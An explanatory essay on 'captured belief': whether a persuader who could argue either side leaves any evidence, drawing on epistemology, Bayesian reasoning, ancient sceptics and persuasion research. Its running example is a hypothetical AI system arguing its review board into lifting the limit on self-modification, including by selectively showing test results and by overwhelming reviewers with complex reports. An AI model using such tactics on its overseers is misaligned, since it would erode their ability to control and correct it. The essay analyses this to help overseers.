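# Could the same persuader have convinced me of the opposite? A test for captured belief

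## What the test asks, and the ideas it borrows from the theory of knowledge

People get many of their beliefs from others who argue for them, such as lawyers, salespeople, colleagues and, increasingly, AI systems. The facts may have convinced them, or the arguer's skill may have, and the two can feel alike from the inside. Suppose a ten-member review board oversees an AI system and forbids it to change its own software until a human engineer has approved the change. The system argues that the board can safely lift this limit. It answers every objection and supplies figures and precedents, and by the end of the afternoon the members, most of whom arrived sceptical, believe it is right. Before the vote, one member asks herself whether the same system could have convinced them just as well that the limit must stay.

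That question is the test. It applies to any persuader, meaning a person or AI system that argues for a claim in order to change a listener's belief, and to any conviction, meaning a belief formed after hearing a persuader. The board member fears capture, which is a conviction that depends on which side the persuader chose and not on the facts. A captured board may still be right. If lifting the limit is safe, the members believe something true, but only because the system happened to argue for it. Capture does not require lies either, since a persuader with many true statements available can choose which ones to present. The test matters to listeners who have to take a good deal on trust, and members who could check every step of the argument themselves would have little need for it.

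### AI systems against expert persuaders

More and more listeners are in that position, because AI systems can now out-argue people who argue for a living, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the first three experiments, each listener rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. Software matched listeners at random with an AI model or a human, without telling them which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

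Compared with that group, the AI models moved opinion by roughly 13 to 14 points. The human persuaders did less well, as the table shows, although the researchers had tried to help them. The debaters, who included four world champions, picked the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them. The best performers in every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

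| Human persuaders in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

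An average shift like this can come from a few people changing sides or from a general softening of views, and here many people changed sides. Of the listeners who initially opposed the stance, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human. In the fourth experiment, listeners could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

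The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better or worse than the coached debaters. The effects also faded. Among listeners who answered again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring for elections, but less so for a review board that votes the same afternoon.

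None of this demonstrates capture. The experiments used policy stances, which have no established right answers, so they measured how well AI persuades and not whether it persuades better when it is right. Testing that requires claims known to be true or false. One finding is worrying, though. Accurate and inaccurate factual claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the other party had made things up. These are correlations between conversations, and persuaders who make many claims may also differ in other ways. Still, listeners showed little sign of filtering out falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a system with aims of its own might sway the people who audit it, which is the review board's situation.

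### Sensitivity and safety

The board member's worry is an old one in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. A belief can be true and held for good reasons, yet still be true only by luck. In 1948, Bertrand Russell gave the example of a person who reads the right time off a stopped clock. Many philosophers have since tried to explain what link between the belief and the fact is missing in such cases, and two proposals have dominated.

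Robert Nozick put forward the better-known version of the first in 1981, though Becker and Black point out that Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman had expressed the idea in the 1970s. A belief is sensitive if, had it been false, the person would not have held it by the same method. With p for the claim and B(p) for the person's believing it, the condition is

¬p □→ ¬B(p)

where ¬ means "not" and the boxed arrow stands for "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...". Philosophers usually evaluate such conditionals by means of possible worlds, that is, complete ways in which things might have gone, ranked by their resemblance to the way things did go. To see whether a belief is sensitive, one goes to the nearest worlds in which the claim is false and looks at what the person believes there. My belief that there is a tree in my garden passes: had nobody planted one, I would see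 a bare lawn and believe accordingly.

The rival condition is safety, which Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have each defended in a version of their own. A belief is safe if the same method could not easily have led the person to a false belief. Sosa's conditional reverses Nozick's:

B(p) □→ p

"If p were false, the person would not believe p" differs from "if the person were to believe p, p would be true". In ordinary logic, "if not A, then not B" is equivalent to "if B, then A", but this equivalence does not hold for conditionals about what would have happened. David Lewis gives an example, repeated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, of a party that Olga attends and Boris avoids. It may be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but it does not follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed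 away too. He might have come precisely because she was absent.

Lewis counts our world as the nearest to itself, so any true belief would satisfy Sosa's formula automatically. Sosa therefore means the stronger claim that the belief is true in all the nearby worlds where the person holds it. Williamson likewise tolerates no error in any close case, while Pritchard is a little more lenient and allows a few errors in worlds that are near but not very near. Sosa's formula also concerns only one claim, whereas Williamson and Pritchard count errors about other claims that the same method might have produced. If somebody tosses a coin to decide which of two sums to believe and lands on the correct one, their belief could not have been false, because a correct sum is correct in every possible world. But the method could easily have produced the wrong sum. Williamson and Pritchard's wider reading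 suits persuasion better, because a board that the system had talked into the opposite view would hold a different belief from the one it holds now.

The belief in Russell's example fails both conditions. *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety* (Sinhababu and Williams, 2015) gives this version of it. You wake from a nap, look at a clock that has always worked, see its hands at 4:30 and believe that it is 4:30. You are right, but only because a speck of dust stopped the clock exactly twenty-four hours ago. Had it been 4:31, you would still have believed that it was 4:30, so the belief is not sensitive. You could easily have woken a few minutes earlier or later and been wrong, so it is not safe.

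A belief can be safe without being sensitive. Comesaña's *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases* gives an example from Jonathan Vogel. I leave a glass of iced water outdoors at noon on a July day in Tucson, Arizona, and a couple of hours later, without looking, I believe that the ice has melted. If the ice had somehow not melted, I would still believe that it had, so my belief is insensitive. But it is safe, because ice could not easily survive that long in such heat. Most people would say I know the ice has melted, which counts against requiring sensitivity for knowledge.

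A belief can also be sensitive but unsafe. In Goldman's example, Mary takes her temperature with a faulty thermometer that happens to give the correct reading of 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. Her belief is therefore technically sensitive, but it is unsafe because the thermometer could easily have misled her on another occasion.

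Both definitions contain the words "the same method", and Nozick's example of a grandmother shows why. She sees her grandson looking well and believes that he is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her that he was fine, and she would believe them. She would therefore hold the belief even if it were false, yet she plainly knows that he is well, because she has seen him. The imagined error comes from a different source, her relatives' word. Nozick therefore held the source fixed and asked what she would believe, by looking, if the boy were ill. Sosa restricted safety in the same way and for similar reasons. For the review board, the method is the conversation with the system, so it does not matter that an engineer's report might have misled the members if they had read one instead.

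The verdict can also depend on how finely we describe the method. Sinhababu and Williams imagine a second clock, which runs backwards between four and five o'clock. The napper happens to read it at 4:30, the one moment in that hour when its hands are right. If the method is looking at this clock, the belief is unsafe, because a glance at almost any other minute would have given the wrong time. If the method is seeing the hands at 4:30, the belief is safe, because during that hour the hands stand there only when it is 4:30. It is also sensitive, because at 4:31 the hands would have stood at 4:29 and the napper would have believed it was 4:29. Yet we would not say that the napper knows the time. The board can likewise describe its method as "listening to this system" or as "listening to this system argue for lifting the limit". Under the first description, it would imagine the system arguing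 the other side, and under the second, it would imagine different facts.

Many epistemologists moved from sensitivity to safety because a sensitivity requirement implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives this as the chief reason for rejecting the requirement. Safety avoids this problem because a world with such a demon is too remote to count as one in which the man could easily have gone wrong. But some supporters of safety have also abandoned it, as Comesaña recounts Sosa eventually did.

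There is less need to choose between sensitivity and safety when judging a persuader. Sensitivity concerns whether the board would still have come to believe that lifting the limit is safe if lifting it were dangerous. Safety concerns whether conversations with this system could easily have left the board with a false belief. A board may want to know both, whatever the right definition of knowledge is.

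### The likelihood ratio

A belief is either sensitive or not, and a board that is deciding how far to trust its own change of mind needs something with degrees. Probability theory supplies it in the likelihood ratio: the number of times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a claim h and an observation e, it is

Pr(e | h) / Pr(e | ¬h)

where Pr(e | h) is the probability of e given h. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way.

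The ratio fixes how far a reasonable person should move. It is easiest to work in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose that before the meeting the board member put the chance that lifting the limit is safe at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that when this system argues for lifting a limit, it convinces boards in 90 percent of the cases where lifting it is safe and 30 percent of the cases where it is not. Since the system has convinced this board, the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4 and the probability to 3/7, about 43 percent. If the system convinced boards 90 percent of the time in both kinds of case, the ratio would be 1 and she should stay at 20 percent, however sure she now feels. To justify 95 percent, she would need a ratio of 76,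 which means a system that convinces boards in 90 percent of safe cases could convince them in only about 1.2 percent of unsafe ones.

The calculation uses only the fact that the system convinced the board. The members have also heard its arguments, and whether the content of those arguments should affect their beliefs further is one of the points in dispute.

A person can be highly confident in a conclusion even when their test of it provides no evidence. Roush's *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* gives the example of a factory where one widget in a thousand is defective. One inspector passes every widget without looking, and can be 99.9 percent confident that any given widget is sound. Another knows nothing about the defect rate and starts at 50 percent, but uses a detector that errs once in a thousand times on good and bad widgets alike. When the detector approves a widget, she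 too can be 99.9 percent confident. Her likelihood ratio is 999, while his is 1 because he would have approved the widget whatever its condition. All his confidence comes from what he knew beforehand, and if someone hands him a crate of defective widgets, he will approve them all. Roush makes the same point about a witness who will say that the defendant is guilty no matter what. This testimony is no evidence of guilt, because it would have been the same if the defendant were innocent.

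The likelihood ratio is a graded version of sensitivity. Nozick's condition concerns what a person would believe if the claim were false. Its probabilistic counterpart, which Roush calls tracking, is that the person should have a low probability of believing the claim if it is false and a high probability of believing it if it is true. The second probability divided by the first is the likelihood ratio of the belief itself, treated as an observation. The ratio grows without limit as the chance of believing the claim when it is false approaches zero, and it falls to 1 when the person is equally likely to believe the claim either way. The match with Nozick's condition is imperfect, because a conditional probability is not quite a statement about what would have happened in the nearest world where the claim is false. The ratio still explains the iced water example. My belief that the ice has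 melted has a ratio of about 1, since I would hold it regardless, but it is reasonable because my prior includes everything I know about July in Tucson. The members of the review board started out sceptical, so they have no such prior to support their belief.

Suppose the board member concludes that the system would have won whichever side it took. On one view, the board's conviction is now worthless as evidence, and the members should go back to what they thought that morning. On a milder view, the conviction is still weak evidence, because false claims are harder to argue for and even a very able persuader will fail with them somewhat more often. Others say her question is the wrong one. They argue that if the reasons the board heard are good, they are no worse because the same system could have misled the board with bad ones.

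## The case for the test: a persuader who can win either way leaves no evidence

People who hold the strictest view, that the board's conviction is worthless as evidence, need only show that the system could have talked the board into the opposite answer just as well. They don't have to catch the system in a lie or find a gap in its reasoning.

### Carneades and the sceptics

The worry is more than two thousand years old. In 155 BC Athens sent three philosophers to Rome, including Carneades, the head of Plato's Academy, to ask for relief from a 500-talent fine. According to tradition, Carneades gave a speech defending justice one day and spoke against it the next, refuting his own arguments.

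Historians accept the embassy, but the evidence for the two speeches is poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) notes that all the ancient sources are much later and that scholars have doubted every part of the story, including whether Carneades gave the speeches. Mas (2020), in *La embajada del 155 a. C*, counts only three writers who report that he spoke both for and against justice. Cicero, writing about a century after the embassy, gave the case against justice to a character who claims to be following Carneades. Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920), passes the story on as hearsay. Lactantius, a Christian writing more than four centuries after the embassy, wanted to show in *The Divine Institutes* that pagan philosophers could not defend justice properly.

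Even if the story is true, it shows only that Carneades argued both sides. Quintilian reports only that he attacked justice as vigorously as he had defended it, and in Lactantius's version he collected the arguments for justice so that he could refute them. Neither writer claims that the same audience believed him on both days.

The senator Cato the Elder's reaction is closer to the board member's worry. Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Elder* does not mention the speeches on justice, but in it Cato complains that men so persuasive could easily get anything they wanted, and he urges the Senate to vote quickly so that the envoys will go home. In Pliny's *Natural History* (translated 1952), Cato's reason is that it was hard to tell where the truth lay when Carneades was speaking. Plutarch and Pliny wrote more than two hundred years after the embassy, so these may not be Cato's own words, but their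 accounts show that educated Romans understood the problem.

Members of Carneades' school regularly argued both sides of a question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cicero*, some did this to show that the arguments for and against a position were equally strong, so that nobody had a compelling reason to accept it. Others did it to find which side was more plausible. Carneades, at least in some of his arguments, allowed people to rely on what seemed persuasive to them, and to be more confident in it the more checks it had survived.

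A rival school, the Pyrrhonists, centred its philosophy on balancing arguments against each other. The main Pyrrhonist whose work survives is Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century AD. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), his sceptic has the skill to find an equally convincing counterargument to any argument. Sextus called this balance equipollence, and held that it leads a person to suspend judgement. If someone infers from the orderly movements of the stars, for example, that a god looks after the world, the sceptic replies that good people often fare badly and bad people well.

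Sextus also considered what a sceptic should do about a theory she cannot refute. In the translation reproduced in LibreTexts' *Pyrrhonism*, he answers that a school's theory existed before the school's founder was born, although nobody could yet see that it was sound. An opposite theory may likewise exist unnoticed today, so the sceptic should not assent yet. The board member is in much the same position, since she has heard one side, cannot answer it, and wonders whether there is an equally good case for the other.

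But Sextus's argument is too broad. It would forbid almost every belief, because some unseen counterargument is possible against any theory, including the best-tested ones. The modern version starts from a more specific claim, that this persuader would in fact have convinced this listener of the opposite. It also returns the board member to her earlier view that lifting the limit is probably dangerous, whereas Sextus's sceptic ends up with no view on the question.

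### The clever arguer and the curious inquirer

The best-known modern statement of the idea is *The Bottom Line* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI. He imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. The boxes have imperfect clues on the outside. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, and a shiny surface may be a bad sign. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B bids more.

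The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B therefore contains the diamond. Above this line he lists clues that favour B, such as its blue stamp and the shine on box A. Each of these clues may be genuine, but he leaves out every clue that favours A.

In Yudkowsky's example, the bids alone determine the arguer's bottom line. The diamond is in box A in some fixed share of the possible worlds where he writes that line, and nothing he later writes above it can change that share. His conclusion is therefore evidence about which owner paid more. If the owners cannot read the clues themselves, his conclusion is not evidence about where the diamond is.

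A second person, the curious inquirer, works in the opposite order. She first writes down all the clues on both boxes, then weighs them, and then writes at the bottom that box B has an 85 percent chance of containing the diamond. If the clues had been different, she would have written a different number. The clues depend, imperfectly, on where the diamond is, so her conclusion does too. Someone who read only the two sheets might find them equally reasonable.

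The arguer is like the witness who would have called the defendant guilty no matter what. He argues for box B just as often when it is empty as when it is full, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions. An owner who knows that the clues favour his box may be readier to hire an arguer, in which case the hiring is a good sign. But an owner who fears that his box is empty may bid more for the arguer because he needs the help, and then the hiring is a bad sign. The argument applies fully only to a persuader whose side was chosen without regard to the facts.

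Yudkowsky meant the parable mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. His example is a driver who does not want to pay for new brakes and looks for reasons why the car might not need them. He cautions against using the parable to dismiss any opponent one dislikes, because if the cleverest arguer in the world says the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

Yudkowsky's parable shows that the arguer's conclusion is worthless as evidence, but the board is also relying on its own change of mind. An arguer who takes either side for money might still fail more often when his client's box is empty, because he would have fewer good clues to list. A buyer who found him convincing would then have some evidence, even though the arguer's willingness to argue for the box was no evidence. The buyer's conviction is worthless too only if the arguer succeeds just as often with an empty box as with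 a full one, so the strict view has to show that he does.

### When false arguments convince as well as true ones

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes this case in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Ages in Chaos* proposes a radically different history of the ancient world. The book seemed obviously right to him until he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he could not understand how he had ever believed it. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he changed his mind several more times.

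The cycle ended when Alexander read other authors of the same kind. Each made a seemingly unanswerable case, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood cannot be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander could see that some of the arguments that had convinced him must be wrong, even without knowing which theory, if any, was right. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad in ancient history, and decided to accept what professional archaeologists believe.

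Alexander argues that if he knows a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and he should keep his prior. He says he trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he applies the principle mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. A board that has to judge a technical argument from a system that argues better than any of its members may well be in that position.

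Alexander's story differs from the board's in that several authors had persuaded him of conflicting things, so he knew from experience how easily he could be led astray. The board member has to imagine how easily she could be, because the board has heard only one persuader argue one side.

### What a conviction is worth

Alexander states his principle without deriving it, but the derivation is short. Let h be the claim that the persuader argues for, and suppose that someone fixed the persuader's side in advance, without regard to whether h is true. Let p be the listener's prior probability for h. Let a be the chance that the listener ends up convinced if h is true, and b the chance that the listener ends up convinced if h is false. The likelihood ratio of the conviction is then a/b, and Bayes' theorem gives the probability that h is true, given that the listener has ended up convinced:

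Pr(h | convinced) = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

When a equals b, they cancel out of the formula and leave p, so the listener should stay at the prior. If both are 0.9 and the prior is 50 percent, out of 100 claims the persuader convinces the listener of 45 of the 50 true ones and 45 of the 50 false ones, so half of the claims the listener comes to believe are true.

Now suppose a is still 0.9 but b is only 0.3, as in the earlier example of the board. The persuader convinces the listener of 45 true claims and 15 false ones. Since 45 of these 60 claims are true, the listener should move from 50 percent to 75 percent. The persuader argues for true claims as well as before, so the whole difference comes from failing more often with false ones.

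So persuasive skill does no harm in itself. A clumsy persuader who convinces people of one in ten true claims and one in ten false claims also leaves them with no evidence. But great skill limits how much evidence a conviction can provide. Since a cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1/b. If a persuader can convince a listener of half of all false claims, then even convincing the listener of every true claim gives a ratio of only 2, which raises the listener's confidence from 50 percent to 67 percent. If the persuader succeeds with nine in ten false claims, the ratio is at most about 1.1, and the listener's confidence should rise from 50 percent to no more than 53 percent.

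How sure the listener feels makes no difference if false claims produce the same feeling. If true claims tended to leave people surer than false ones did, the strength of a conviction would be some evidence, and one would have to compare how likely true and false claims are to produce that strength. Alexander rules this out by supposing that false arguments sound *just as* convincing. The formula also doesn't cover what the listener might learn by checking the content of the arguments.

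The board member asks whether the system could have convinced her that the limit must stay, while b is the chance that it would convince her that lifting the limit is safe if that were false. Supporters of the test connect the two by arguing that if the system would convince her of either claim, it can convince her of a falsehood, because lifting the limit is either safe or not. They then assume that it would do about as well if the other claim were the false one.

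### How often a careful listener can end up convinced

The argument so far depends on b, which a listener may be unable to measure. Probability theory also limits how often anyone who updates correctly can end up highly confident, and a listener can check whether they exceed that limit without knowing which claims were true.

The limit exists because a correct updater's expected posterior, before seeing the evidence, equals the prior. In the example where a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the listener has a 60 percent chance of being convinced and moving to 75 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases the persuader fails, which is evidence against the claim. The persuader would fail with 5 of the 50 true claims and 35 of the 50 false ones, so the listener should drop to 5/40, or 12.5 percent. The average is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 12.5, or 50 percent, which equals the prior.

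The same is true in general. For each possible outcome e, the chance of e multiplied by the probability of h given e is the chance that e and h occur together. Adding these up over all the outcomes gives the total probability of h:

Σ Pr(e) × Pr(h | e) = Σ Pr(h and e) = Pr(h)

The idea is also intuitive. If the board member could predict at noon that she would rightly be 95 percent sure by five o'clock, she would already have good reason to be that sure at noon.

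Now let F be the chance that the listener ends up with a probability of t or more. Those outcomes contribute at least F × t to the average, and the remaining outcomes cannot contribute less than zero. The average is the prior p, so F × t is at most p, and therefore

F ≤ p / t

A listener who starts out 50 percent confident in a claim and updates correctly can expect to reach 90 percent confidence or more at most 0.5/0.9 of the time, or about 56 percent. The table gives the limit for other cases.

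| Prior | Limit for reaching 50% | Limit for reaching 75% | Limit for reaching 90% | Limit for reaching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| 30% | 60% | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 56% | 53% |

No tactic gets a persuader past these limits if the listener correctly allows for it. A persuader may hide unfavourable facts, but a listener who knows this will treat silence as a bad sign and give less weight to the favourable facts.

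But a persuader can reach the limit exactly. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow show how in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially believes there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty, and will convict if that rises to 50 percent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. She may choose what kind of investigation to run but must report its result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

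With no investigation, the judge would always acquit. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of every 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50 percent chance of guilt, just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor wins 60 percent of her cases, even though the judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and makes no mistake in reasoning. This matches the limit in the table, 0.3/0.5.

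The prosecutor wins this often only because the judge will convict on a 50 percent chance of guilt. If the judge required 90 percent, the prosecutor could win at most a third of her cases. When listeners start from a modest prior, a persuader can convince them both often and strongly only if they update incorrectly.

Suppose the board member admits that, before the meeting, she would have given the system a 90 percent chance of making her 95 percent sure that lifting the limit is safe. Her prior was 20 percent, so she could consistently have given that outcome a chance of at most 21 percent. This inconsistency doesn't show that her new conviction is wrong. Her prior may have been too low, perhaps because she suspected that there was a good case for lifting the limit and had not yet taken this into account.

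Asking about the other side rules out this defense. Suppose she would also have given the system a 90 percent chance of making her 95 percent sure that lifting the limit is dangerous, if it had been instructed to argue for that. If her prior for "safe" is p, her prior for "dangerous" is 1 − p, so the highest reasonable chances are p/0.95 and (1 − p)/0.95. These add up to 1/0.95, or about 105 percent, whatever p is, but her two expectations add up to 180 percent. No prior could make both reasonable, so she must expect to update wrongly on at least one side. She can apply this form of the test without knowing whether lifting the limit is safe.

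Suppose the system argues 100 yes-or-no questions before two comparable boards each, for "yes" at one meeting and for "no" at the other. In 180 of the 200 meetings, it brings the board to 90 percent confidence in the answer it argued for. It argued for the right answer in exactly 100 meetings, so at least 80 of the 180 convinced boards must be wrong. That is an error rate of at least 44 percent, when boards that are 90 percent sure should be wrong only about 10 percent of the time. An observer could work this out without knowing the answer to any of the questions.

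## The case for partial evidence: false claims are harder to argue for

A conviction is worthless as evidence only if the persuader succeeds exactly as often with false claims as with true ones. People who hold a milder view think this rarely happens. Making a convincing case takes work, and a persuader of ordinary ability cannot do it for many false claims. An estate agent can make a damp flat sound charming, but she will struggle to convince a buyer that it has a sea view when he can see from the window that it doesn't. A persuader's truth advantage is how much more often they succeed with true claims than with false ones. If it is above zero, a conviction is at least weak evidence.

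The strength of this evidence depends partly on the listener. In Yudkowsky's auction, a buyer who is often convinced by arguments for empty boxes learns little from being convinced again.

### Methods that favour the truth

Some ways of persuading work better for the side that is right. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), Alexander calls these asymmetric weapons, and calls methods that work equally well for both sides symmetric weapons. Violence is symmetric, because being right doesn't make anyone better at fighting. Documentaries are symmetric too. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and survived thanks to research the company paid for. If both hire good film-makers, Alexander expects both films to convince people, whatever the facts are.

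He thinks logical debate is asymmetric, because under ideal conditions the side that is right can present stronger evidence and cite more experts. Those conditions require both people to want to be there, accept that they might be wrong, and stick to the question, with no audience to impress. Even then, he says, debate works slowly and its victories are only partial. When he published a case against Donald Trump on his blog, some of Trump's supporters replied that it had shifted their views a little but not changed their vote. If he is right, a board that goes from sceptical to certain in one afternoon has some reason to suspect that it was persuaded by more than logic.

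The review board can use this distinction to ask what convinced it. Figures that the members checked for themselves favour the truth, while fluency, speed and quantity of text are available to either side. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders seemed to come from how much text it produced, so that advantage may have little to do with being right.

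In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, however, Alexander later suggested that debate can favour the wrong side when the easy arguments support one side and the difficult ones support the other. For example, he believes the United States should pay members of Congress and cabinet secretaries $1 million a year. The raise would cost about $2 per person and might attract slightly better people to jobs that involve trillion-dollar decisions. But he expects he would lose that argument on Twitter, where an opponent need only ask why he wants to give money to millionaires while single mothers go hungry.

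One can disagree with Alexander about salaries and still accept that on some questions the truth advantage is negative, so a conviction is evidence *against* the claim. The board's question could be one of them. People see the delays from waiting for an engineer's approval every week, but they don't see the accidents that the limit prevented, so the case for lifting the limit may be easier to make even if it is wrong.

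### What a one-sided speaker still reveals

The board members can consider what the system told them as evidence, as well as the fact that it convinced them. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky examines this kind of evidence by imagining that the law forbids the clever arguer to say anything false but lets him leave things out. If he points to a blue stamp on box B, it seems the buyer must become more confident. But if she becomes more confident every time he mentions a favourable clue, an arguer with enough clues to choose from can make her believe anything.

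Yudkowsky's solution is for her to consider both the clue and the fact that this arguer chose to mention it. He illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two times in three. At the start, that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin is biased towards heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

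If the speaker picked those three flips before looking at the results, the chance of a heads bias rises from 50 percent to 89 percent. If he reports three heads whenever there are at least three, it rises only to 59 percent, because even a coin biased towards tails produces three or more heads in about 70 percent of runs of ten flips. If he always reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance falls to 6 percent.

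The board can reason in the same way. Suppose the system has tested changes to its own software in a sealed environment, and each trial either passed or failed a safety check. Each trial has an 80 percent chance of passing if lifting the limit is safe, and a 40 percent chance if it is dangerous. The members have time to examine four results, and the system shows them four genuine passes. Each pass is twice as likely if lifting the limit is safe, so four passes seem to give a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. A member who started out 20 percent confident that lifting the limit is safe would become 80 percent confident.

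That is correct if the system ran only four trials. If it ran more and shows four passes whenever it has them, the members have learned only that there were *at least* four passes. The table shows how much weaker that evidence is.

| Trials the system ran | Chance of at least four passes if lifting the limit is safe | Chance if it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Member's new probability that it is safe |
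|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 2.6% | 16 | 80% |
| 6 | 90% | 18% | 5.0 | 56% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 62% | 1.6 | 29% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 98% | 1.02 | 20% |

The members see the same four results in every row. With twenty trials to choose from, the system could almost always find four passes even if lifting the limit were dangerous.

Omitted results can be even stronger evidence. Suppose the members know that the system ran ten trials and have time to look at all of them, but it shows them only four passes. The obvious explanation is that the other six trials failed. Each failure is three times as likely if lifting the limit is dangerous, so the ratio for all ten trials is 16/729, or about 0.02, and the member's probability drops from 20 percent to about half of one percent.

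A member who has done this calculation should not count her conviction as additional evidence, because it came from the same results. Her conviction is useful mainly when she cannot assess the content properly and has to ask how often she feels convinced of things that turn out to be false.

Yudkowsky also explains why selection does not justify ignoring unwelcome arguments. A person who knows a dispute well has probably already heard the best arguments for her own side, so when an opponent cites an awkward fact, she has no reason to assume that undiscovered facts in her favour will balance it. Someone new to the subject who has heard only one side should be more careful, and the board is in that position on the system's trials.

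### How a sceptical listener can recover the truth

Economists have shown that a listener can learn everything that matters from a speaker who cares only about winning, under the right conditions. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman whose commission rises with how much a customer buys. The salesman knows several facts about the product's quality. He can reveal or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer can tell if he is withholding something.

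Suppose the system has a safety score for the proposed change, a whole number from 1 to 5, with each value equally likely. The system can show the board the score or withhold it. The board knows that the system has a score and that its goal is to get the limit lifted.

1. Suppose the board initially treats silence as an average score, which is 3. A system with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing it.
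2. Silence now has to mean 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. A system with a 3 would therefore do better by showing it.
3. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a system with a 2 would show it as well.
4. The board can now conclude that a silent system has a score of 1.

The system ends up revealing its score in every case, because even silence gives it away.

Milgrom's general proof is shorter and uses the rule that a correct updater's expected posterior equals the prior. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than full disclosure would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so the estimate can never be too high either, because there are no underestimates to offset overestimates.

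In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that, contrary to common belief, a listener may not need competing advocates to get all the relevant information if she reasons well about the speaker's strategy, understands which facts are relevant and knows what the speaker wants.

If all this were true of the review board, the member could answer no to her question. If the system had argued for keeping the limit, the board would have treated silence as a sign of a *high* score. The system would then have had to reveal the score for the same reason as before, so the board would have reached the same conclusion whichever side the system took.

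### When the persuader is far more capable than the listener

This result holds only if the listener can check what the persuader tells her, knows what it wants, knows that it has the relevant facts, and draws the right conclusion when it stays silent. All of this becomes harder when the persuader is much more capable than she is.

The most obvious problem is that some evidence is hard to check. A board member can confirm a single score, but she may not be able to tell whether a 300-page safety analysis is sound, even if every sentence in it is true. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) ran an experiment in which senders had to report their information truthfully but could make the report as complicated as they liked. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time and usually benefited from doing so. The receivers understood that senders were using complexity to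 hide bad news, but they overestimated their ability to work out what the reports meant and were still misled.

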